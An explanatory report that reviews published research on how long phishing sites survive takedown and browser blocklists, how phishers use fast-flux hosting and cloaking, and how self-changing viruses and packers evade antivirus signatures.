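A phishing email does little harm if the website it links to no longer exists. Besides filtering the emails, banks therefore try to get hosting companies or domain registrars to remove the fake sites, which is called takedown. Takedown has to be quick because victims may already be visiting a site when the bank learns of it.

### How a phishing site goes up and comes down

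Phishers avoid using their own computers, which investigators could trace. Moore, Clayton and Stern, in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, estimate that about 75% of phishing sites are on hijacked machines and about 20% are on free web space, where anyone can upload pages. The phisher copies the bank's pages, includes the bank's name in the web address and usually has the stolen details emailed to him.

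| What the phisher used | Who can remove it | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Free web space | The hosting company | Little, since it can simply cancel the account |
| A hijacked machine | The machine's administrator, often reached through the internet provider | Finding the right person |
| A domain name he registered | The registrar | The registrar may have to break a contract on a stranger's word |

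Moore (2008), in *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, describes how takedown requests are made. Customers, members of the public and spam filter companies report suspicious addresses. Most banks hire specialist takedown companies, whose staff check these reports and ask the right host or registrar to take the site down. Browsers and spam filters also receive the confirmed addresses for their blocklists.

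*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) reports that courts and police rarely take part in removing phishing sites, and that no law prescribes what a take-down request must contain. In 2003, when phishing was new, complaining that a site had copied a logo or used a font without permission often worked better than complaining about the phishing itself. Taking down a phishing page doesn't repair the hijacked machine that hosted it, and attackers hijacked about 22% of these machines again within 24 weeks.

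### Measuring how long sites lasted

*Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) used reports from PhishTank, a public site where volunteers submit suspected phishing addresses and vote on them. PhishTank recorded when a site was first reported but not exactly when it disappeared, so Moore and Clayton wrote their own testing program.

The program fetched every page twice an hour and calculated a fingerprint of its contents. Phishing pages did not normally change once they were up, so a new fingerprint meant that someone had removed or replaced the page. If a server did not respond, the program kept trying for at least 48 hours before it counted the site as gone. This method could date a removal to within about 30 minutes.

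These are the results for eight weeks between February and April 2007. The next part explains rock-phish and fast-flux.

| Kind of site | Number | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sites | 1,695 | 62 | 20 |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 | 55 |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 | 111 |

The mean lifetimes are much higher than the medians because a few sites lasted for weeks. Hosts removed 57% of ordinary sites within 24 hours of the first report, but one site survived for more than 17 weeks. That site alone added about 1.7 hours to the mean and hardly affected the median.

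The lifetimes of ordinary sites fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median lifetime = e^μ

mean lifetime = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The lognormal distribution fitted to removal times for ordinary sites had a μ of 3.01 and a σ of 1.47. These values give a median of 20 hours and a mean of 60, close to the measured values. A lognormal distribution can arise when many independent factors multiply together. For example, if an inexperienced host triples the removal time and a language barrier doubles it, a site that would have lasted 20 hours lasts 120. Rock-phish domains also fit this distribution, but there were too few fast-flux domains to confirm that they did.

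These lifetimes have errors in both directions. They are too short because they are counted from the first report, when the site may already have been up for days. They are too long as an average for all phishing sites because Moore and Clayton left out sites that were already down before their first test. About half the phishing sites on Yahoo's free web space were down before they appeared in PhishTank.

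Moore and colleagues later estimated the size of the first error for sites reported in one week of September 2008. They assumed that each site was already up when the first spam advertising it arrived. This raised the estimated mean lifetime of ordinary sites from 52 to 134 hours and the median from 18 to 30 hours. The estimates for fast-flux domains hardly changed, because defenders noticed those domains within hours of the first spam.

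It can also be uncertain when a site's life ends. *Dead Phish* points out that some users may still reach a site after it counts as removed, because internet providers store copies of domain records.

### Pooled machines and rotating addresses

The rock-phish gang got its name from a folder called "rock" in its early web addresses. It accounted for about half of all PhishTank reports in the 2007 study. Its system worked like this:

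1. The gang hijacked machines and installed a proxy on each, a program that passed visitors' requests to a hidden server. That server held up to 20 fake bank sites.
2. It bought many domain names, usually short and meaningless ones.
3. It ran its own name servers, which translated each domain name into the address of a working proxy.
4. When a provider disconnected a proxy, the name servers gave out the address of another.

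On all but one occasion in the eight weeks, the gang had between 2 and 22 working proxies, and any of them could serve any of its sites. If a bank got one proxy disconnected, the link in the phishing email therefore still worked. A registrar could suspend one domain, but the gang had up to 75 working at a time, and the others continued to use the same proxies.

The gang also put different text in each link, so blocklists that matched exact addresses missed most of them. The 18,680 rock-phish reports in PhishTank covered only 421 domains.

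The gang's whole system failed once, when all the machines running its name servers went down. Moore and Clayton noted that nobody was systematically trying to suspend the domain names of those servers. If someone did, they expected the gang to switch to numerical addresses, which would be less flexible.

The gang began testing fast-flux in February 2007 and used it more widely from March. A fast-flux domain name leads to several machines at once, typically five or ten, and the name servers replace the set frequently, sometimes every 20 minutes. If a provider disconnects one of five machines, the other four still work, and the domain soon leads to a different five. The 72 fast-flux domains that Moore and Clayton observed used 4,287 addresses in eight weeks, about 60 each. Disconnecting individual machines was therefore almost pointless, and the only practical remedy was to suspend the domain.

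Registrars did not always cooperate. They could not easily recognise the fraud because the domain names did not resemble a bank's. Providers had the same difficulty because they found no bank pages on the proxies they inspected. In 2007, the blocklist operator Spamhaus quarrelled publicly with the Austrian registrar nic.at, which had at first refused to remove rock-phish domains.

### How many victims faster removal might prevent

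Some hijacked web servers published their visitor statistics. Moore and Clayton obtained usable statistics for 20 ordinary phishing sites, which showed how many visitors each day reached the page that appears after someone submits their details. On average, 21 people reached that page on the day a site was first reported, and 15 on the next day.

Many of these people had entered nonsense. The researchers read 414 responses that phishers had accidentally left exposed, and only 200 looked real. Others gave addresses such as "123 Do you think I am Stupid Street". Taking half of the 36 responses gives 18 victims, the researchers' estimate for a site removed within a day of being reported. They added 8 for each further day:

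victims = 18 + 8 × (lifetime in hours − 24) / 24, for lifetimes of at least 24 hours

A site that lasts 62 hours, the mean for ordinary sites, would have about 31 victims. Removing it after 24 hours would reduce this to 18, so about 13 people would disclose their details in the extra 38 hours.

The researchers estimated losses by multiplying 30 victims per site by 9,347 fake bank sites a year and by $572 per victim, a figure from the research company Gartner. This gave about $160 million. Assuming that the rock-phish gang stole at least as much, they put the total at no less than $320 million. Gartner's own figures implied $2 billion.

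The formula leaves out people who gave their details on the days before the first report. It also assumes a steady flow of victims after the first day, although the average number of responses then varied between 5 and 25 a day. One site that the researchers excluded for lack of data received more than 500 responses in a single day. The share of real responses came from a separate, smaller set of sites, and none of the visitor data came from rock-phish or fast-flux sites.

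The number of victims at the mean lifetime is also not the same as the mean number of victims. Suppose one site lasts 4 hours and another lasts 120, which still gives a mean of 62. The second site has 50 victims. The first has 3 if the first day's victims arrive evenly through the day, or 18 if they all arrive in the first few hours. The average is therefore between about 27 and 34 victims.

### Why some sites stayed up for days

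Takedown companies claimed to remove sites within a few hours, but measurements showed that removal took days on average. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that this was because rival companies did not share their lists of sites, and a bank's takedown company could act only on the sites it knew about.

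Moore and Clayton compared six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two takedown companies, according to the abstract reproduced by CircleID (2008). Sites lasted about five days longer if the company responsible for removing them never learned of them, and about two days longer if it learned of them late. The researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

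Most of the potential gain from sharing was at one of the two companies. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, added up the hours that sites imitating each company's client banks had stayed online. For one company, the total was 1,005,000 hours in six months, and he estimated that sharing would have reduced it to 418,000. For the other, he estimated a reduction from 78,000 to 61,000.

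These estimates may be too high if the sites a company missed were also harder for anyone else to find or remove. Eric Olson, a vice president of the takedown company Cyveillance, argued against sharing in a comment on the blog post, saying that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give weaker competitors the data they had paid to collect. Moore and Clayton pointed out that antivirus companies had shared samples since the early 1990s.

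In their 2008 study of incentives, Moore and Clayton looked at sites imitating two brands of one large online company. Sites the company knew about lasted about 4 hours on average, whether they were on free web space or hijacked machines. Sites it didn't know about lasted more than 100. The researchers then compared phishing with other illegal sites:

| Kind of site | Who sought its removal | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
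|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing known to the imitated company | That company | About 4 | 0 |
| Phishing on fast-flux | Banks | 96 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow services, which pretend to hold buyers' money | Volunteers | 222 | 24.5 |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority | 308 | 188 |
| Images of child sexual abuse | Police and national hotlines | 719 | 288 |
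| Pharmacies on fast-flux | Apparently almost nobody | 1,371 | 1,405 |

(A median of 0 means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers' first test.)

Moore and Clayton concluded that the motivation of whoever requests the removal matters more than the law or the hosting method. Pharmacies lasted 14 times as long as phishing sites on the same type of hosting. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal almost everywhere, but routing reports through national police forces and hotlines delayed their removal. Banks contacted hosts in any country directly. Fast-flux hosting still made a difference, since banks took far longer to remove phishing sites that used it, despite having strong reasons to remove those too.

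The 2008 averages for rock-phish (70 hours) and fast-flux domains (96 hours) are lower than those for 2007. This does not prove that removal became faster, because the researchers used different sources of reports.

### Which sites the spam advertised

A site that stays up for a month may do little harm if nobody sends links to it. Moore and colleagues therefore matched sites first reported in the last week of September 2008 with spam collected by IronPort. Fast-flux sites made up 3% of the total but accounted for 68% of the phishing spam. Their true share of the spam may be lower, since IronPort's archive was more likely to miss small mailings. The archive contained spam for 103 of the 120 fast-flux domains but about a tenth of the 4,084 ordinary sites.

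Fast-flux gangs also sent less spam advertising sites that had already been removed. About 23% of their mailings continued for more than a day after the domain's removal, compared with 35% for ordinary phishing sites. Only 0.003% of fast-flux spam messages were sent after removal, compared with 4% of ordinary phishing messages. Part of that difference arose because the gangs sent their mail quickly, with 85% of it going out on the first day of a mailing.

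If a fast-flux site was still up a week after detection, there was a 75% chance that the gang would send more spam for it, compared with 35% for an ordinary site. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009) gives the 75% figure as if it applied to all phishing sites. Even at 35%, late removal can still protect people.

### Adaptation or better organisation

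The difference in lifetimes does not by itself show that phishers adapted to takedown. Moore and Clayton compared different kinds of phishing over the same eight weeks, not one gang before and after a change in takedown. In their data, a well-organised gang's sites lasted longer, but the gang could have chosen its system for other reasons, such as using proxies to hide its main server from investigators. The researchers themselves wrote that the gang had "invented (or stumbled upon)" a successful formula.

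The number of rock-phish machines removed each day had a correlation of 0.74 with the number added, which suggests that the gang replaced lost machines automatically. These replacements kept the attack running but did not change its method. For domains, the correlation was only 0.34. The gang bought new domains even while the old ones still worked, perhaps because spam filters had begun to block the old ones.

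Phishers also benefited from moving to inexperienced companies. Phishing sites appeared on the Italian free host alice.it in April 2007, and the company removed none of them until early May. Rock-phish domains ending in .hk and .cn also lasted longest in their first month of use. The gang behind them may have looked for slow registrars, or it may simply have bought domains wherever they were cheap. The data did not support defenders' suspicion that phishers launched sites just before weekends to exploit administrators' absence, since those sites lasted no longer than others.

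The Avalanche gang may have succeeded rock-phish, according to Dark Reading's *Two-Thirds Of All Phishing Attacks Generated By A Single Criminal Group*. iTnews' *Avalanche the most prolific phishing group of 2009* reported that the gang used fast-flux and registered domains at one to three registrars at a time, looking for inattentive ones. The *Global Phishing Survey* for the second half of 2009, from an industry association called the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), attributes two-thirds of all phishing attacks to Avalanche.

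The Avalanche gang's domains lasted less than half as long as other phishing domains, so better organisation no longer meant longer lifetimes. In a SecurityWeek article, the domain registry Afilias celebrated a fall in the median lifetime of phishing attacks, from 19.5 hours in early 2008 to under 12 in late 2009. Much of this fall may reflect Avalanche's large share of attacks, since other phishing sites stayed up longer in late 2009 than they had earlier that year.

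APWG's *Global Phishing Survey* for the first half of 2010 reports that the Avalanche gang changed its activities in November 2009 and then gave up traditional phishing to distribute malware. This is the clearest case of substitution in these studies, and it came after registrars had generally improved their response to the gang, according to Rasmussen in *Global Phishing Survey*. Takedown probably contributed to the change, although malware may also have been more profitable. Nobody recorded when each registrar became faster or when the gang left it, so we don't know how long the gang took to react.

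## Browser blocklists and phishing pages that hide from them

Taking down a phishing page depends on a host or registrar, but a browser maker can show a warning in its place while the page is still online. Google, Microsoft and Opera each run or buy a blocklist of such pages. Google's list, Safe Browsing, also protects Safari and Firefox, and in December 2019 it covered about 80% of desktop users and 92% of mobile users, according to *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020). During that study, one large takedown company took a median of 23.6 hours to remove real phishing sites, while Google blocklisted simple test sites about an hour after a report.

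A blocklist operator doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but has to find the page and confirm that it is phishing before victims reach it. The operator checks the page with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Without this check, the blocklist would block some legitimate pages, partly because many phishing pages sit on hijacked servers alongside a real business's own pages.

### Cloaking

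Phishers respond to browser blocklists with cloaking: they show a harmless page to security crawlers and the phishing page to victims. If the crawler gets only an error message, the blocklist operator may dismiss a correct report of phishing.

Server-side cloaking runs on the phisher's web server, which chooses a page based on the visitor's request, for example the internet address it came from. Client-side cloaking runs as JavaScript in the visitor's browser. In *CrawlPhish*, Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021) found client-side code that waits for the visitor to do something, examines the browser's characteristics, or exploits differences between crawlers and real browsers. Phishers often add redirection, so the link in the email passes through another address before reaching the phishing page.

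Many phishers get all this ready-made in a phishing kit, a package with everything needed to set up a fake site. In *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk about this research, Doupé counts 1.5 million filter rules in 2,300 files from such kits. Phishers used these files heavily to block security organisations.

### Test sites with and without cloaking

To measure how well cloaking works, researchers from Arizona State University and PayPal built harmless imitations of PayPal's site, reported them as phishing and watched which browsers blocked them. *PhishFarm* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2019) describes 2,380 such sites. The main test, in July 2018, used 1,980 of them, divided equally into six groups. One group admitted every visitor. The other five each admitted only one kind: phones, desktop computers in the United States, desktop computers elsewhere, visitors not on a phishing kit's list of crawlers,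 or browsers that ran JavaScript.

| Test sites | Crawler reached the page | Blocked in at least one browser | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cloaking | 97.4% | 49.4% | 126 minutes |
| With cloaking | 61.4% | 23.0% | 238 minutes |

According to Doupé, no browser blocked any of the phone-only sites, and Google never blocked the sites that admitted only American visitors. Chrome, Safari and Firefox showed no phishing warnings on phones because of a fault that Google later fixed.

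The researchers reported each site to only one organisation, so some blocklist operators may not have known about it. The 49.4% therefore reflects poor sharing of reports as well as poor detection. In the PhishTime experiments, Oest and colleagues reported most sites to several organisations at once to avoid this problem.

They also started from real attacks. Of 4,393 phishing addresses imitating PayPal, only 183 were not blocked within two hours. At least 146 of these used server-side cloaking, and 96 went offline without any browser blocking them. The researchers then copied the phishers' methods in 2,862 test sites, launched in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020, and checked each one at least every ten minutes for a week. The table gives the share of sites blocked and the median delay in hours and minutes, averaged over the rounds.

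| Test sites | Google's list on desktop | Microsoft Edge | Opera on desktop | Chrome and Safari on phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloaking | 92.9%, 0:57 | 93.2%, 2:48 | 60.5%, 0:55 | 57.8%, 17:30 |
| Open only to phones | 100%, 0:55 | 100%, 2:39 | 44.0%, 0:38 | 0% |
| Server filter against crawlers | 100%, 1:37 | 100%, 10:47 | 42.6%, 0:40 | 0% |
| Redirection and cloaking combined | 84.3%, 2:43 | 86.6%, 10:01 | 51.9%, 2:33 | 9.3%, 11:19 |
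| Visitor must solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs | 0% | 42.6%, 3:06 | 0% | 0% |
| Visitor must move the mouse or click a pop-up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By 2019, a single simple filter no longer kept a reported phishing page off Google's desktop blocklist. But Chrome and Safari on phones blocked none of the sites that only phones could open, and phishing by QR code sends its victims to phones.

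Redirection was probably less effective than the table suggests. In the third round, Google blocked only 65% of even the uncloaked sites, apparently because PayPal's crawler had stopped visiting most reported pages. The redirection tests ran only in the first four rounds, so this bad round lowers their average more. Over the same four rounds, Google blocked an average of 91% of uncloaked sites, about 6 percentage points more than with redirection and cloaking. The clearer effect was on delay, which tripled from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes.

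Nearly every browser failed to block phishing pages that waited for human behaviour. Edge caught some of the CAPTCHA pages, but only because Microsoft's software classified their disguised code as malware, and the researchers thought phishers could easily avoid this detection.

A person who has seen a phishing page can help get it blocked when the crawler fails. In the last round, the researchers launched 108 sites that admitted only American visitors. They reported half to Google by URL alone and half through a Chrome extension that also sent a screenshot and the page's source code. Google blocklisted 20.4% of the sites reported by URL alone and 90.7% of those reported through the extension, though the latter took a median of more than ten hours.

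All the test sites imitated one brand, and the direct reports to Google may have favoured its list over the others. Timing also began only when the researchers sent their report, but a real phishing page can collect passwords for hours before anyone reports it.

### When the victims arrive

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a way to measure those hours. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the company they imitate, or send the victim to the real site afterwards. The company's logs record the time of each such request, and often a cookie that identifies the customer. From October 2018 to September 2019, the researchers collected 19.4 million requests that one large financial company received in connection with 404,628 phishing addresses. The logs covered about 39% of the hostnames known to imitate the company.

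The researchers filtered out crawlers and built the timeline from customers whose accounts an attacker later accessed or used for fraud. They counted a page as detected once its address appeared in a feed of known phishing sites.

| Event | Average time relative to detection |
|---|---|
| First visit by a non-victim, probably the phisher testing the page | 9 hours 42 minutes before |
| First victim | 8 hours 44 minutes before |
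| Browser warnings reach their full effect | About 7 hours after |
| Last victim | 12 hours 26 minutes after |

An average attack therefore lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. Between 62% and 63% of the victims arrived before the attack was detected. Two hours after detection, browser warnings had cut the attacks' effectiveness against people with protected browsers by more than half, and after seven hours by more than 90%.

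Most of the defenders' delay thus came before detection. Warnings shown in every browser at the moment of detection would still have come too late for more than 60% of the victims. User reports were no quicker, since the first one arrived an average of 9.6 hours after an email campaign began. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before a blocklist stops them.

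The 21 hours apply to single addresses, and the researchers looked only at the week before and the week after each report. When Oest and colleagues grouped addresses by domain, campaigns lasted 13.55 days on average, and the largest continued for 259 days on one hijacked domain. The top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of visits by known customers. When the researchers reported some of the largest attacks, the phishers had moved to another address on the same server by the time blocklists listed the reported one. Their attacker lag was close to zero because the kit generated new addresses easily and they could switch without waiting for the old address to be listed.

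### How common client-side cloaking became

In the CrawlPhish study, Zhang and colleagues examined 112,005 real phishing sites from 2018 and 2019. Their program ran every branch of a page's JavaScript, including branches that a crawler would not normally trigger, and compared the resulting screens. If one branch led to a login form and another to something harmless, the program classified the page as cloaked. This client-side cloaking appeared on 23.3% of the sites in 2018 and 33.7% in 2019.

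These shares are probably too low, because the sites came from a feed of detected phishing pages, which would never include a page that hid perfectly. The shares also don't show how long attackers took to adapt, because nobody has matched the increase to the dates when particular blocklists became able to detect particular tricks.

The researchers also launched 150 harmless sites with client-side cloaking. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them and Edge blocked 21, according to Doupé.

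The 35,067 cloaked sites in the sample contained only 1,128 distinct implementations of cloaking, an average of about 31 sites per implementation. One programmer's method can therefore spread to many phishers through a kit. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, a proposal to measure blocklist delays continuously, warns that methods used by a few gangs can quickly become ubiquitous. This copying can also help defenders. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (Reaves and Kapravelos, 2025) describes a program that groups phishing pages by kit with 97% accuracy, so analysts would not have to study every page separately.

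### How long phishing sites last now

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses from APWG's feed over five months. Their crawler visited each address every 30 minutes and stopped after three failures in a row. The mean lifetime was 54 hours and the median was 5.5 hours. The mean is doubtful because the separate means for sites that Google did and did not blocklist imply an overall mean of only about 40 hours.

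Google's blocklist did much worse in this study than in PhishTime, listing only 18.4% of the addresses. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google had no access to APWG's feed, but in 2019 it had listed 98% of the PhishTime sites reported only to APWG, so perhaps the sharing had since stopped. Many pages may also have gone offline before Google's crawler could check them, which would fit the shorter median lifetime of unlisted sites (2.7 hours, compared with 7.9 for listed ones). The researchers also checked addresses against a downloaded copy of the list, which would not show pages that a browser's built-in classifier caught.

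They also report that 84% of phishing sites were down before Google detected them. This figure seems to come from comparing the sites' lifetimes with Google's average delay of 109 hours. A few very late listings raised that average, but half of the listings came within 5.8 hours.

Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for sites that changed once. The researchers credit the changes with prolonging the sites' lives, but the comparison doesn't establish this. A crawler that visits every half hour needs at least 50 hours to see 100 changes, so only sites that had already survived for two days could enter the group with more than 100 changes.

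In one campaign against Instagram users, though, phishers changed the destination of their redirects nine times within 24 hours, or about every 2 hours 40 minutes. Google took about that long to add redirected test pages to its blocklist in 2019. At that speed, it would have blocked each address at about the time the phishers stopped using it.

### Faster defence or disposable sites

The recent median is little more than a quarter of Moore and Clayton's for ordinary sites in 2007, but the studies measured different things.

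| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, 2007 | First report to PhishTank | Page changes, or server is silent for at least 48 hours | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| *Sunrise to Sunset*, single addresses | First victim | Last victim | 21 hours | Not given |
| *Sunrise to Sunset*, whole domains | First victim | Last victim | 13.55 days | Not given |
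| *7 Days Later* | Listing in APWG's feed | Three failed visits in a row | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |

A page can stay online long after its last victim visits, so the 21 hours don't show that sites disappeared sooner than in 2007. The first and last rows measure more similar things, but Moore and Clayton left out sites that were down before their first test and merged many addresses that belonged to the same site. Lee and colleagues counted every address, so a phisher who produced hundreds of short-lived ones pulled their median down. Their quicker cut-off for treating a site as down probably mattered less, because only 3.2% of sites came back after three failures.

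If the median lifetime of phishing sites really did fall, hosts and registrars may have become faster at taking them down, or phishers may have begun to plan for short campaigns. Among 90,356 phishing domains imitating the ten leading brands, 67% went offline because the domain name no longer resolved, 27% because the page was missing and 5% because the server timed out. These figures do not settle the question, because a domain name stops resolving whether a registrar suspends it or a phisher deletes it.

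Fake delivery-company pages are the best evidence that phishers deliberately keep their pages short-lived. Pages imitating the United States Postal Service had a median lifetime of 1.8 hours, while Google took an average of 30.5 hours to add such pages to its blocklist, so the blocklist is unlikely to have driven most of them offline. Lee and colleagues suspect that the phishers were using a fast, aggressive strategy, but a registrar that acted quickly against the pages could also explain the short lifetimes.

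The mean has also fallen much less than the median. It was three times the median in 2007 and ten times the median in the recent data. Many disposable pages alongside a few durable ones would produce this pattern, but so would hosts that now remove most pages quickly and are still slow to remove the rest.

Matching registrars' suspension records with logs of victims' visits could help distinguish between the two explanations. Visits should dwindle before a page goes offline if the phisher abandons it because it has stopped making money, but end abruptly if a registrar suspends it while victims are still arriving.

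## Self-changing viruses and packed malware against signatures

Phishing kits generate new web addresses automatically, and malware writers can also automate changes to their files. To get past signatures, virus writers built programs that changed a virus's bytes in every copy, so antivirus companies had to look for a part that stayed the same.

### From fixed signatures to emulation

A computer virus is a program that spreads by attaching copies of itself to other programs. Nachenberg (1997), who worked at Symantec's antivirus research centre, describes in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* how viruses and scanners had developed on personal computers by 1996. The first viruses that infected program files made exact copies of themselves, so an analyst could pick out a sequence of bytes unique to the virus, and a scanner could search files for it.

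Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine, which unscrambles the body when someone runs the infected program. Most of these viruses used a new key for each infection. In Nachenberg's example, which shifts letters along the alphabet, "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT" with a key of 1 and "XKTWU" with a key of 2, so a signature taken from one scrambled body does not match the other. But the decryption routine was identical in every copy, so analysts took their signatures from that instead.

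Most of these routines were small, and short signatures are more likely to match a harmless program by chance. To avoid false positives, scanners also tried a few simple ways of decrypting the rest of the file and looked for the known virus in the result.

A polymorphic virus changes the decryption routine as well. It carries a mutation engine, a program that writes a new routine for each infection. The routines do the same job with different instructions, and the more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of them. Analysts at first wrote a separate detection program for each engine. Each program took days or months to write. These programs slowed the scanner and caused false positives, because some of the decryption routines looked like parts of legitimate software.

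In about 1995 and 1996, several antivirus companies adopted a better method called generic decryption:

1. The scanner loads the program into an emulator, a simulated computer where it cannot harm the real one.
2. The program starts to run. If it is infected, the virus's own decryption routine unscrambles the body.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed.
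4. If the scanner finds a known virus body, it reports the virus. If it finds nothing for long enough, it gives up.

Generic decryption works because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy. According to Nachenberg, virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine, while an analyst using generic decryption could add detection of the virus in minutes or hours.

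It is difficult to decide when the scanner should stop emulating a program. Emulating each program for five minutes would expose almost every polymorphic virus, but the scanner would be too slow to use. If it stopped after 15 instructions, it would miss some of them. Some virus writers exploited this limit by filling the decryption routine with instructions that do nothing. They could also use instructions that only certain processors support, which an emulator for a different processor might not handle correctly, though such a virus would infect fewer machines.

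Histories of computer viruses usually name Cascade (1987) as the first encrypted virus and 1260 (1990) as the first polymorphic one. Going by those dates, virus writers took about three years to move from encryption to polymorphism, and antivirus companies took roughly another five to adopt generic decryption widely. These intervals only roughly indicate how long each side took to adapt, because a first example does not show when a technique became common, and hand-written detection programs caught some polymorphic viruses in the meantime.

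### Viruses that rewrite themselves, and Cohen's theorem

Metamorphic viruses rewrite all their code at each infection, for example by reordering instructions or adding useless ones, so they have no fixed body for an emulator to expose. Regswap, a Windows virus from 1998, changed which processor registers (small internal storage slots) its instructions used. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) had already described this kind of virus, an "evolutionary virus" that inserted random statements between the ones it needed.

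To recognise every version of such a virus, a scanner would have to work out what a program does, however its code is written. Cohen proved that no scanner can do this without error. Suppose that someone has built a detector, D, that examines any program and always correctly decides whether it is a virus. A virus writer can then write a program, P, that contains D and uses it to examine P itself:

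- If D classifies P as a virus, P does nothing. P is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
- If D classifies P as harmless, P infects other programs, and D is wrong again.

A detector that is always right therefore cannot exist. Cohen used a similar argument to prove that no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent.

The proof leaves open how well real scanners can perform. It rules out only a detector that makes no mistakes on any possible program, so it is consistent with a scanner that is wrong about one program in a billion and also with a useless one. P is also very unusual, because it contains a copy of the scanner. A scanner could block every program that does, probably with few false positives. Cohen himself considered accepting some false positives and some missed viruses to catch many others.

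Cohen also observed that a suitable scanner can detect any particular virus, and that a suitable virus can get past any particular scanner. In his example, a scanner looks for "1234567" on a program's first line, and the virus writer gets past it by changing the line to "123456". This is the simplest form of the adaptation cycle, and Cohen's proof does not establish how quickly each side adapts.

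### Packing, and why scanners cannot block it

Cohen also imagined a useful virus that, with the user's permission, would compress programs to save disk space and decompress each one when it ran. A packer does the same job without spreading. *WaveAtlas* (2015) defines a packer as a program transformation whose output decrypts or decompresses part of its own code as it runs.

A malware writer can run one finished program through a packer repeatedly, using a different encryption key each time. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values (about 3.4 × 10^38), so the writer can make a practically unlimited number of different files without rewriting any of the program.

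The unpacking routine, like a virus's decryption routine, cannot be encrypted. But a signature for that routine would match everything the packer has processed, including legitimate software. Software companies pack their programs to make them smaller, protect their intellectual property and prevent unlicensed use.

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, studied files that a security company had analysed for its customers over about three years. They found packing in 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the harmless ones. An experiment described in Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* gave much lower figures of 37% for malware and 6% for harmless software. The two sets of files came from different sources, and packing is easy to miss.

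Blocking all packed files would be a bad policy with either set of figures. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 new programs are malicious. If 75% of malicious programs and 50% of harmless ones are packed, the policy would block seven or eight malicious programs and 495 harmless ones. If the shares are 37% and 6%, it would block about four malicious programs and 59 harmless ones.

Many antivirus products came close to this policy anyway. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial packer called Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged 564 of them, or 92%. Many researchers use VirusTotal's results to decide which files to count as malware, so detectors trained on those files can pick up the same bias against packed programs.

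The researchers assembled 50,724 real programs to study packing under controlled conditions. Of these, 33,681 were packed malware, 12,647 were packed but harmless, and 4,396 were harmless and unpacked. They ran the programs through nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 more files. About 95% of the new files still behaved like the originals, so packing had changed little beyond their appearance.

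Even telling which of the original files were packed was difficult. The researchers used two systems that ran each program and several tools that looked for signs of known packers. They examined 20 malicious files that every system and tool had classified as unpacked, and found unpacking code in 18.

### Custom packers

A well-known packer is less useful to a malware writer once scanners treat it as suspicious. He can instead write his own or pay a service to repack his malware. Symantec, which sold protection against custom packers, reports in *Cloak and Dagger* that by 2015 it saw them in more than 83% of malware attacks.

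In *SoK*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015) measured how complex these packers were. They ran 685 files made with off-the-shelf packers and 7,729 malware files submitted to Anubis, an online analysis service, between mid-2007 and mid-2014. All the malware files looked packed, but three identification tools did not recognise the packer. The researchers took at most one file per malware family per month so that heavily repacked families would not dominate. During the analysis, 6,088 of the malware files unpacked themselves.

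| Type | How the program unpacks | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine unpacks the whole program | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several routines run in order, each unpacking the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several routines run, with jumps back to earlier ones | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Some of the packer's code keeps running alongside the program | 12.6% | 13.8% |
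| V | The packer unpacks each piece of the program only when needed | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | The packer also repacks each piece after it has run | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The first four types at some point put the whole original program in memory, where a scanner could search it. With Types V and VI, a scanner that searches memory only once will find just part of the program. Malware writers could already get such packers, but only about 1% of the custom-packed files used one. The custom packers also showed no clear trend towards greater complexity over the seven years.

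Type V and VI packers are harder to write and slow the program down. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that a Type III packer may be enough to defeat automated scanners. If so, malware writers had no reason to use a more complex one. Many spammers also kept using old software as long as it worked.

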